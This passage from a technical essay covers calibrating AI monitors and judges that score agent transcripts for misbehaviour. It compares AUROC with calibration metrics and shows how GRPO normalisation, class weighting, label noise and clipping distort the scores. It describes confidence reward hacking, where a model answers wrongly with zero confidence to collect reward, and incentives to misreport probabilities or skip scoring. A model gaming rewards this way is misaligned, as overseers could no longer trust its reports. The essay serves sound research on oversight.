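| 0.01 | 30 | 390 | 7.1% | 0.0614 |

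The AUROC is now (380 × 480 + 90 × 425 + 30 × 195) / 250,000 = 0.906. The top and bottom groups each hold 42% of the transcripts and the middle group 16%, so ECE is 0.42 × 0.0852 + 0.16 × 0.0375 + 0.42 × 0.0614 = 0.068.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.884 | 0.906 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.128 | 0.147 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.005 |
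| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.122 | 0.108 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.068 |
| Log loss in nats (lower is better) | 0.399 | 0.440 |

In Murphy's decomposition, the Brier score fell by 0.014 because resolution rose by 0.019 while reliability worsened by only 0.005. Uncertainty stayed at 0.25 because half the transcripts are bad. The change in reliability was small because the reliability term squares the gaps between score and frequency, and the new gaps are all below 0.09.

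The log loss got worse, so two strictly proper scoring rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether the training helped. A bad transcript scored 0.1 has a log loss of 2.3, and one scored 0.01 has 4.6. The lowest group now has 30 bad transcripts instead of 40, but their total log loss rose from 92 to 138.

After RL, 7.1% of the transcripts in the lowest group are bad, down from 10%, but their score is only 1%. The scores in that group add up to about four expected bad transcripts among the 420, but there are actually 30. Before RL, the scores in the lowest group added up to 40, which matched the actual number of bad transcripts.

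This can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a false alarm takes an engineer one hour and a missed case takes 19, so it makes sense to review every transcript with a probability above 0.05. Before RL, all the scores are above 0.05, so the engineer reviews everything and spends 500 hours on benign transcripts. After RL, the engineer skips the transcripts with a score of 0.01. The false alarms now take 110 hours, but the 30 missed cases take 570. The total is 680 hours, 180 more than before, even though the monitor ranks better and has a lower Brier score. If the skipped transcripts had scored 0.071, the engineer would have reviewed them too, and the total would still be 500.

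The scores still contain the information gained in training. Replacing the three scores with the observed shares would leave the AUROC at 0.906 and lower the Brier score to 0.103 and the log loss to 0.350, both better than before RL.

### From a higher AUROC to more trust

A developer who sees the AUROC rise might reason as follows:

1. On the test set, the AUROC rose from 0.884 to 0.906.
2. The monitor has therefore become more likely to score a random bad transcript above a random benign one.
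3. A monitor that separates bad from benign transcripts better also gives scores that are closer to the true frequencies.
4. The scores therefore deserve more trust as probabilities than they did before.

The first step is a measurement, so the developer should check that the gain isn't due to chance. With 500 transcripts of each kind, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01. If the gain is real, the second step follows from the definition of AUROC, except that AUROC also counts half a point for each tied pair.

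The third step is false. The same ranking can come from calibrated scores or from scores that are far too extreme, as the example with squared odds shows. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for models that predict whether an LLM will succeed at a task, warns that raising the AUROC doesn't necessarily improve calibration. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls the two properties "fully orthogonal", because a model can have either one without the other.

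Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse, but in practice the two can also improve together, for example when a model learns which features of a transcript matter and how much. Whether they do depends on the training method.

The example does support the weaker conclusion that the order of the scores deserves more trust after RL. A reviewer who opens the 420 highest-scoring transcripts finds 380 bad ones after RL, compared with about 370 before. This helps a team that starts from the top and reviews as many transcripts as it has time for, but not one that compares each score with a threshold based on how serious each kind of error is, or adds up scores to estimate how often its agents misbehave. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticises AUROC for the same reason, since medical decisions often depend on thresholds, calibrated risks and differences in how serious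 errors are.

### When ROC curves cross

In the example, the ROC curve after RL is never below the curve before RL, so the trained monitor's true-positive rate is at least as high at every false-positive rate. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee this. One curve can be higher at low false-positive rates and lower elsewhere, and which curve has the higher AUROC then depends on which of the two gaps between them has the larger area.

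Suppose another monitor uses two scores. It gives the high score to 300 of 500 bad transcripts and 5 of 500 benign ones, and the low score to the rest. After training, it uses three scores. It gives the highest to 100 bad and 5 benign transcripts, the middle to 350 bad and 95 benign, and the lowest to 50 bad and 400 benign.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.87 |
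| Bad transcripts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 60% | 20% |
| Bad transcripts caught at a 20% false-positive rate | 68% | 90% |

The 68% figure depends on the user flagging some of the low-scoring transcripts at random to reach a false-positive rate of 20%. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 13%. A company that monitors 100,000 benign transcripts a day would get 20,000 false alarms at a 20% rate, so it would probably have to operate near 1%, where training has cut detection by two thirds. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that medical screening also requires a very low false-positive rate, and that statisticians developed partial AUROC for such needs. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) recommends comparing the ROC curves directly where possible, though this becomes cumbersome with many models.

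ROC curves probably cross often. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so they compare versions with similar curves, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to be higher everywhere. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues, in which a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets. The same reasoning applies to successive versions of a monitor during training.

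Hand also has a more fundamental objection to AUROC. For any given levels of harm from a false alarm and a missed case, some threshold gives the lowest total loss. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to averaging these lowest losses over different levels of harm, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two monitors by AUROC therefore means weighting the possible harms differently for each, although the harm from a missed case does not depend on which monitor missed it. The Brier score uses the same weights for every monitor.

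The objection assumes that users choose the best threshold for their costs. A team with a fixed review budget works differently, and AUROC then has a consistent meaning, as Gulati and Wunder's result on review budgets also shows. Hand gives the formula. If every budget from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average share of positive cases caught is

f/2 + (1 − f) × AUROC,

where f is the base rate. In the RL example, this average rises from 69.2% to 70.3%.

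### Breast-cancer models trained on rebalanced data

In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ways to predict five-year survival in early breast cancer. They fine-tuned PREDICT v3, an established prognostic tool, on data from a clinical trial with 7,563 patients. They also trained two kinds of tree-based model and combined all three models in an ensemble.

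Only 187 of the patients, or 2.5%, had a recorded death from breast cancer. Models can have trouble learning from so few positive cases, so the team also trained on rebalanced data, in which an algorithm generates artificial examples to make the two outcomes more equal in number. They measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities along a smoothed curve. The ICI is similar to ECE but doesn't use bins. The table gives medians over ten runs, all on patients held out from training.

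| Model | ICI, original data | ICI, rebalanced data | AUROC, original data | AUROC, rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT v3, not retrained | 0.042 | – | 0.738 | – |
| Fine-tuned PREDICT v3 | 0.005 | 0.334 | 0.799 | 0.812 |
| Random survival forest | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.744 | 0.784 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.040 | 0.554 | 0.783 | 0.792 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.287 | 0.746 | 0.787 |

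All four models trained on rebalanced data ranked patients better than PREDICT v3 did, but their calibration was far worse. A likely reason is that they learned the wrong base rate. If deaths made up half of the training data instead of 2.5%, the odds of death in that data would be 39 times too high. A model that fitted it well would predict a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk was 2.5%. Multiplying everyone's odds by 39 keeps patients in the same order, so it wouldn't change AUROC.

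The calibration result is much stronger than the ranking result. Pilgram and colleagues treat differences in AUROC below 0.1 as negligible, and all the gains here are smaller. PREDICT v3 gave no prediction for about a quarter of the patients because of missing information. The fine-tuned version had the same missing predictions, so it gives the fairest comparison with the original tool, with AUROC rising from 0.738 to 0.812.

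The team also tried choosing models by AUROC instead of ICI, without rebalancing. For the fine-tuned tool, AUROC barely rose, from 0.799 to 0.803, but ICI rose from 0.005 to 0.103. For the random survival forest, ICI rose only from 0.003 to 0.008. Selecting for ranking therefore doesn't always harm calibration much, but it doesn't protect against large losses in calibration.

Good calibration didn't always carry over to new patients. In data from a second trial, the tool fine-tuned on the original data had about the same AUROC as PREDICT v3 (0.707 against 0.701), but its calibration was worse, with an ICI of 0.079 against 0.034. In US cancer registry data, the fine-tuned tool was better than PREDICT v3 on both measures.

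### Better calibration without better ranking

The opposite can happen too. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) tested a way to correct the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small LLM, on multiple-choice medical questions. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The model first answers a question, explains its answer and states its confidence. It then writes four questions about the factual claims in its explanation and answers each of them twice, once with the explanation in view and once without. The final confidence is

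stated confidence × (1 − share of the four questions with inconsistent answers).

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 and two inconsistent checks ends up with a confidence of 0.45. The chosen answer doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE without check | ECE with check | AUROC without check | AUROC with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 100 questions | 52.0% | 0.374 | 0.185 | 0.537 | 0.678 |
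| MedQA, 250 questions | 54.4% | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.574 | 0.556 |
| MedMCQA, 100 questions | 45.0% | 0.469 | 0.323 | 0.501 | 0.437 |
| MedMCQA, 250 questions | 42.8% | 0.469 | 0.271 | 0.536 | 0.503 |

The check reduced ECE on all four sets, but AUROC fell on three. Martinez explains that the check lowers confidence overall, which improves calibration because the model was very overconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.9. But consistency is a poor guide to correctness, so the check lowers confidence in right answers with muddled explanations and leaves it high for wrong answers with consistent ones.

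These sets are small and consist mostly of questions on which differently prompted versions of the model disagreed. An AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 250 questions and 0.06 with 100, so the three falls could be due to chance. The safer reading is that the check improved calibration a lot but did not reliably improve ranking. Calibration was still far from good. On the smaller MedMCQA set, average confidence with the check was 44.0% and accuracy was 45.0%, yet ECE was 0.323 because confidence was too high for some answers and too low for others. When Martinez combined the check with votes from four specialist versions of the model, both ECE and AUROC were better than the single unchecked model's on all four sets.

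Song and colleagues report a similar split for a method that estimates, while an LLM is still reasoning, whether it will reach the right answer. With only simple numerical signals, such as the model's uncertainty about its next token, the method had a lower Brier score than a moving average in all nine settings, but its AUROC was below that of the best simple baseline in eight. Because the baselines differ, these results don't show that one change improved the Brier score and harmed the ranking. Signals from the text of the reasoning, such as phrases in which the model checks or corrects itself, raised AUROC above the best simple baseline in seven of the nine settings.

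## Training a judge on labelled cases with a scoring rule

A judge scores an output that another system has already produced. By the time it reads a transcript, the agent has either misbehaved or not, and nothing the judge writes can change the label. Developers can therefore use the negative Brier score as the whole reward,

reward = −(q − y)²,

and the judge does best by reporting its true probability. A model that rates its own answers also chooses the answer. It can give one that it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and collect the highest possible reward, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call confidence reward hacking.

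A weaker version of the problem occurs when the judge writes a verdict and its confidence in that verdict, but the reward scores only the confidence. If a transcript has a 0.9 probability of misbehaviour, "misbehaved" with confidence 0.9 and "did not misbehave" with confidence 0.1 get the same expected reward. Both convert to a score of 0.9, but someone who reads only the verdict may get the wrong one. Asking the judge directly for the probability of misbehaviour avoids this.

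Most developers don't reward judges with a scoring rule. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method is RL with a 0/1 reward for the verdict. As with a scoring rule, the judge can't improve this reward by changing the case. In *JURIST* (2026), for example, a judge selects among candidate programs, and its reward depends on the selection rather than on how good the candidates are.

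But a 0/1 reward makes the probability behind the verdict too extreme. A judge that answers "yes" with probability q has an expected reward of 1 − |q − y|, which is equivalent to the plain-distance loss and so pushes every score towards 0 or 1. A developer who reads the score from the yes/no tokens will find scores near 1 where 0.7 would be right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence from such rewards and suggests subtracting the probability that the judge gave to the answer it sampled. A "yes" then gets a reward of 1 − q if it is right and −q if it is wrong. On average, training with this reward moves q in the direction that lowers the Brier score, so the best q is the true probability.

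### Targets for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also use a proper scoring rule. If the target text is "yes" for a positive case and "no" for a negative one, fine-tuning trains the judge on the log loss of its score, as long as the judge gives almost no probability to other tokens. If 70 of 100 similar transcripts have the target "yes", the average loss is lowest at q = 0.7. The targets contain only "yes" or "no", so the developer has to read the score from the token probabilities.

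Training targets that include reasoning before the verdict spoil the judge's calibration. Whoever wrote the reasoning usually knew the verdict, so the text before the yes/no token almost reveals it. The loss on that token then trains the judge to agree with the reasoning, and the probability it gives will be close to 0 or 1 even when the case is doubtful.

To train a judge to write a score, a developer can first have a stronger model, the teacher, score the transcripts. The developer then trains the judge to reproduce those scores. The loss compares the judge's text with the teacher's and doesn't use the labels, so the judge ends up with the teacher's calibration. If only 60% of the transcripts that the teacher scores 0.9 contain misbehaviour, a judge that imitates the teacher perfectly will be just as overconfident.

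In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) also criticise other stand-ins for the true probability. Average accuracy over a group of similar questions is a good target only if the questions are equivalent. Agreement between repeated samples takes extra compute and adds noise. Using the label itself as the target score doesn't work either. If a case has a 70% chance of being labelled 1, a judge trained on targets of "1" and "0" learns to write 1 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the other 30%, so its average is calibrated but every single score is as extreme as possible.

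ConfTuner keeps the written number and changes the loss. The model gives a probability πᵢ to each whole number i from 0 to 100, and the loss is

Σᵢ πᵢ (y − i/100)²,

which is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it sampled its number. Unlike the usual loss on text, this one is lower for 80 than for 10 when the label is 1. If the true probability is p, the number i has an expected loss of (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p). The total is a weighted average of these losses, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to p. Training needs only one label per case.

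Li and colleagues trained three small models to rate their own answers to 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The table gives averages over all five.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
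| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Training improved both calibration and ranking, though Qwen remained badly calibrated. Some of the calibration was specific to the training data. Llama's ECE after training was 0.041 on HotpotQA but 0.196 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often mislead people.

One of their tests is close to a judge's task. They trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, which Llama could not change. Llama's average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. Llama's AUROC was still poor at 0.628, though higher than GPT-4o's 0.595. This suggests that training on labels helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the Brier loss, because GPT-4o had no such training.

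### One step of GRPO with a Brier reward

With RL, a Brier reward can fail because of how the algorithm processes it. Suppose a transcript is positive with probability 0.7 and the judge samples two scores for it, 0.6 and 0.9. The 0.6 is closer to the true probability. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

| | Label 1 (70% of the time) | Label 0 (30%) | Average |
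|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.6, mean subtracted | −0.075 | +0.225 | +0.015 |
| Advantage of 0.6, mean subtracted and divided | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |

The advantages of 0.9 and 0.6 are equal in size and opposite in sign. With only the mean subtracted, training favours 0.6 by 0.015 on average, because the advantage of 0.9 is much further below zero when the label is 0 than it is above zero when the label is 1. Division removes this difference in size. The advantage of 0.9 is then 1 in 70% of cases and -1 in the other 30%, so training favours 0.9, even though it is the worse score.

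*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The score closer to the label therefore gets the same advantage however much closer it is. If p, the probability that the label is 1, is above 0.5, the higher score is closer more often, so training pushes the scores towards 1 whether p is 0.55 or 0.95. If p is below 0.5, training pushes them towards 0.

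Larger groups lose the same information when they contain only two distinct rewards, which can easily happen if the judge writes only a few different numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the advantages in such a group don't depend on how far apart the rewards are. It proposes subtracting the mean and leaving out the division.

### Weighting positive cases

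In large groups with many distinct scores, the division has an effect similar to class weighting, which developers sometimes use on purpose. When misbehaviour is rare, a developer may multiply the loss on positive cases by some w above 1 so that training doesn't neglect them. The expected Brier loss becomes

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Setting its slope to zero gives −2wp(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 0, so the best score is

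q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

This multiplies the true odds by w. With w = 19, a true probability of 0.05 becomes a score of 0.5. Including 19 copies of every positive case in the training data has the same effect, as does weighting any other strictly proper scoring rule. Either way, the judge learns the probability for a population with 19 times as many positive cases. The breast-cancer models trained on rebalanced data probably went wrong in the same way.

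The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't reveal the distortion. A developer who knows w can undo it by dividing the odds of every score by w. If the developer added the weight because missed cases do more harm than false alarms, it is simpler to train without it and lower the threshold. Flagging weighted scores above 0.5 selects the same transcripts as flagging unweighted scores above 0.05.

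*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards creates a similar weight. In large groups, GRPO divides the contribution from positive labels by approximately σ₁, the standard deviation when the label is 1, and the contribution from negative labels by approximately σ₀, the standard deviation when the label is 0. Positive cases therefore have a weight of w = σ₀/σ₁ relative to negative cases, and this weight depends on the judge's current scores.

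The size of this weight is easy to estimate if the sampled scores lie close together around some value m. A small change in the score changes the Brier reward by 2(1 − m) times that amount on a positive case and by 2m times that amount on a negative one. So w is about m/(1 − m), the odds of the current score, and the score that training favours has

odds = true odds × odds of the current score.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7. While the judge's scores are around 0.5, the weight is 1 and training correctly pulls them towards 0.7. Once they reach 0.7, the favoured odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, a score of 0.84. At 0.84, the favoured score is 0.93. The scores keep rising in this way whenever the true probability is above 0.5, because the favoured score stays above the current one, and they keep falling whenever it is below 0.5. A monitor of rare misbehaviour would therefore end up giving almost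 every transcript its lowest possible score.

When the scores lie close together, all smooth proper scoring rules, including the log loss, have the same ratio of σ₀ to σ₁, because a rule's weight on thresholds changes both standard deviations by the same factor. This supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that the overconfidence isn't limited to the log loss.

With more than two outcomes, the effect is less predictable. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division then favours a forecast that divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of that outcome's rewards. This can make the forecast too extreme or too flat, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

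### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested GRPO with a log-loss reward in two settings. In the simpler one, they simulated 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own random rate of positive answers. A toy model had to learn a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The answers came from a laboratory screen, and half were positive.

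They compared GRPO with two methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction, and RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group.

| Method | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
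| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the simulation, ordinary GRPO scored every category with a true rate above 0.5 at 0.99 and every category below it at 0.01. AUROC fell because categories with true rates of 0.05 and 0.45 got the same score. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 hardly changed in either setting, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem.

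The figures for ordinary GRPO in the gene experiment come from late in training. The reward on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the predictions would end up. A developer who stopped at the best validation reward would probably see less damage.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated that a Brier reward has a similar bias, but they didn't train a model with one. Ye and colleagues used a Brier reward to train GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Like a judge, a forecaster can't change the outcome it is scored on.

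They ran GRPO with a Brier reward and with a log reward, each with and without the division. With the division, both the Brier score and the log score got steadily worse during training, whichever was the reward, while accuracy stayed about the same. The forecasts became too extreme. In Murphy's decomposition, most of the decline was in reliability rather than resolution, so recalibration after training might repair much of it. Recalibration would not have worked in the simulation, where different categories ended up with the same score.

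Ye and colleagues note that developers of earlier forecasting models had already left out the division. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) use a calibrated judge's score as the reward for another model, and they also leave out the division so that the score keeps its scale.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise, but was harmful when they were noisy and close together. A judge's Brier rewards are often close together. On a positive case, scores of 0.88 and 0.90 earn −0.0144 and −0.0100, and in a group of two the division turns this small gap into advantages of −1 and +1. For a judge whose scores should be probabilities, the evidence favours leaving the division out.

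### Why training narrows the spread of scores

If the scores that a judge samples for one transcript have mean m and variance v, the expected squared error is

(m − p)² + v + p(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.7 and the judge writes 0.5 in half of its runs and 0.9 in the other half. The mean is correct, but the variance of 0.04 raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.25. Training can remove this extra loss just by making the judge write 0.7 every time.

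After such training, agreement between runs no longer indicates certainty, because a perfectly trained judge would write 0.7 in every run for a case it is quite unsure about. The loss can also fall just because the scores vary less between runs, without the judge learning anything new about misbehaviour. Reducing this random variation can raise AUROC too, because the variation puts some transcripts in the wrong order. To find out how much of a gain comes from less noise, a developer can average several of the untrained judge's scores for each transcript and compare the trained judge with those averages.

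The spread of scores within a group can also shrink too early. If all the scores are 0.9, the judge learns nothing from that transcript, even if the right score is 0.7.

Some of the variation between runs is useful. A judge that reasons before it scores may detect in one run that the agent rewrote a test and miss this in another, and the two scores should then differ. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable loss into an information gap, which comes from evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, which comes from stating a probability that doesn't fit the evidence it did find. A proper scoring rule rewards narrowing either gap.

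To measure the two separately, they had models make forecasts from fixed sets of articles. Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Replacing the untrained model's articles with those the trained model had found lowered the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model made the forecasts. So most of the gain in this test came from turning the same evidence into better probabilities.

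### A bonus for separating positives from negatives

A developer who wants a higher AUROC might add a bonus for giving positive cases higher scores than negative ones. A simple version adds λq to the reward on a positive case and subtracts λq on a negative one. On balanced data, where half the cases are positive, the average bonus is λ/2 times the gap between the mean score of the positive cases and the mean score of the negative ones. The expected reward is

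−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + λ(2p − 1)q,

which is highest at

q = p + (λ/2)(2p − 1).

With λ = 0.4, a true probability of 0.7 becomes a score of 0.78, and 0.3 becomes 0.22. The bonus stretches the scores away from 0.5 but keeps their order, so it makes the judge overconfident without improving the ranking. It can even harm the ranking at the extremes, because scores can't exceed 1. Every case with a true probability above 0.86 gets a score of 1, so the scores no longer rank those cases against each other.

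The distortion is much larger when positive cases are rare, because each one then has a large effect on its group's mean. With a base rate of 1% and the same bonus of 0.2 times the gap between the two means, the best score for a case with a true probability of 0.05 is 0.45, and every case with a true probability above about 0.10 gets a score of 1.

A bonus based on AUROC itself wouldn't change which scores give the highest expected reward. Ranking cases by their true probability maximises expected AUROC, so scores equal to those probabilities maximise both parts of the reward. Replacing the comparison of ranks with the difference between scores makes training easier, but it also rewards scores that are more extreme than the true probabilities.

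### Wrong labels

A proper scoring rule rewards the judge for estimating the probability that the recorded label is 1, which differs from the probability of misbehaviour if reviewers make mistakes. If they flip each label with probability e, the best score is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If each label has a probability e = 0.1 of being wrong, the judge's best score for a case with a true misbehaviour probability of 0.9 is 0.82, a modest change, but for a case with a true probability of 0.01 it is 0.108. If reviewers never accuse an innocent agent but miss 30% of misbehaviour, the best score is 0.7p, where p is the true probability, so every score is too low.

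Neither kind of error changes the order of the best scores as long as it is equally common in all transcripts and e is below 0.5. But reviewers probably miss well-hidden misbehaviour more often. Suppose one transcript has a 0.6 probability of containing misbehaviour that reviewers miss half the time, and another has a 0.4 probability of containing obvious misbehaviour. The best scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the transcript less likely to contain misbehaviour ranks higher.

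If the test labels contain the same errors, the judge will look perfectly calibrated. A developer who knows the rate e at which labels are randomly flipped can correct the judge's probability q by computing (q − e)/(1 − 2e), but for rare misbehaviour the estimate of e has to be very accurate. If the true e is 0.09 and the developer assumes 0.10, the formula turns a true probability of 0.01 into a number slightly below zero.

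### Format penalties

A judge sometimes writes no valid score, and the reward for such malformed outputs affects whether training favours honest scores. Under the negative Brier score, an honest score has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If a malformed output received 0, the highest reward any score can receive, the judge would maximise its reward by never writing a score. With a reward of −0.1, a malformed output would still have a higher expected reward than an honest score whenever p is between 0.11 and 0.89. Any reward below −0.25, the lowest expected reward for an honest score, removes this incentive.

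Bereket and Leskovec gave malformed outputs the worst reward that any permitted score could earn. Ye and colleagues added a separate format term that is zero for a valid output and negative otherwise. They show that this term leaves the best forecasts unchanged as long as the model can produce them in the right format.

A separate format term can be hard to combine with leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In *GDPO* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to use software tools from one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The share of its outputs with the correct format was 76% with ordinary GRPO and zero without the division. *GDPO* solved this by normalising each reward separately, but dividing a Brier reward by its own standard deviation would bring back the overconfidence. It seems safer to leave the Brier reward undivided and adjust the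 size of the format penalty by hand.

### Clipping and limits on the score

In RL, clipping can mean limiting how much a single update can change the probability of an output. Bereket and Leskovec tried a loose limit and a very strict one in their simulation, and GRPO without the division had an ECE of 0.005 with both.

The other kind of clipping keeps the log loss from becoming infinite, but it can reward the judge for misreporting its probability. Ye and colleagues point out that the log score is no longer exactly proper if the code puts a floor under the probabilities. Suppose the code raises the probability that the judge gave to the recorded label to 0.01 whenever it is smaller. If the true probability is p, a judge that reports 0 has an expected loss of p × ln 100, or 4.6p. When p is 0.02, this is 0.092, compared with 0.098 for a judge that reports 0.02. Reporting 0 is the best choice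 for every true probability below about 2.7%, the range that matters for rare misbehaviour. Clipping the score itself to between 0.01 and 0.99 before computing either loss removes this incentive, but it also removes any difference between scores below 0.01.

Limiting the judge to certain numbers has a similar drawback. Tan and colleagues show that, for a broad class of reward schemes, the judge's best choice is one of the two permitted numbers on either side of the true probability. If the smallest permitted number is 0.01, a transcript with a true probability of 0.001 will get a score ten times too high.

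### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many developers subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model from the reward. This limits how far training can move the scores. If one considers only the score and ignores the rest of the output, the best policy gives each score q a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(−(q − p)²/β).

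Training moves the average score only part of the way from its starting value to the true probability. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a bell curve around 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true probability is 0.7. The average score after training is about 0.74 with β = 0.001 and 0.87 with β = 0.01. A model that starts out overconfident therefore stays somewhat overconfident, and more so when the penalty is stronger.

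Leaving out GRPO's division makes this more likely. Divided rewards typically differ by about 1, while undivided Brier rewards may differ by only 0.01, so a β that worked with the division may be far too strong without it. Bereket and Leskovec obtained good calibration with a coefficient of 0.001, but they used a log reward, which varies more than a Brier reward, and they didn't try other coefficients. A developer who trains with a Brier reward should therefore check calibration at several values of β.

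## What fine-tuning did to AUROC and calibration in measured cases

Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) show that the model was well calibrated before post-training and clearly less so afterwards. Post-training is the fine-tuning, usually including RL, that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Later work mostly agrees. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models became overconfident after RL, but it also cites exceptions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that models trained on human feedback state confidences that are better calibrated than their token probabilities, and *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that slow reasoning can improve calibration. A calibration plot doesn't give the AUROC, so the GPT-4 plots don't show what happened to the ranking.

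The studies below measured both AUROC and calibration. In several of them a model rates its own answers, so AUROC measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Training such a model changes its answers as well as its confidence, so the right-or-wrong labels differ before and after training, while a judge's labels stay the same.

### RL that rewards only right answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. They trained one version with RLVR, rewarding it only for correct answers, and asked it to state its confidence only after training. They tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs in place, and on six new question sets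 that ranged from obscure facts to school mathematics.

| | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after RLVR | New sets, before | New sets, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On HotpotQA, ECE and the Brier score improved while AUROC fell to chance. A model that always states a confidence of 1 would produce these numbers. All its answers are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. They also fall in one bin, with average confidence 1 and accuracy a, so ECE is 1 − a. The squared error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the Brier score is also 1 − a. With an accuracy of 63%, both are 0.37, as in the table. The histogram of the model's confidences is consistent with this, since almost all of them lie between 0.9 and 1.

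If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence before training was about 0.93, the sum of its ECE and its accuracy (0.397 + 0.53). Training raised average confidence to about 1. ECE fell only because accuracy rose by 23 percentage points, while average confidence could rise by at most about 7.

On the new question sets, accuracy hardly changed, and the same rise in confidence made ECE worse. The RLVR model's ECE is within 0.01 of 1 − a on each of the six sets. Results for Qwen3-8B, a newer model, fit the same explanation. Its accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 61.1% before training to 62.7% after, and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.36.

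If a judge always reports a confidence of 1 in its own verdicts, training that makes the verdicts more accurate lowers ECE, even though the confidence still doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. Training can't improve the calibration of a monitor's score in this way, because it doesn't change how many transcripts contain misbehaviour.

### A good ranking hidden in the answer's probabilities

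Besides the RLVR model's written confidence, Damani and colleagues evaluated the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. On HotpotQA, this average had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method they tested, and an ECE of 0.36.

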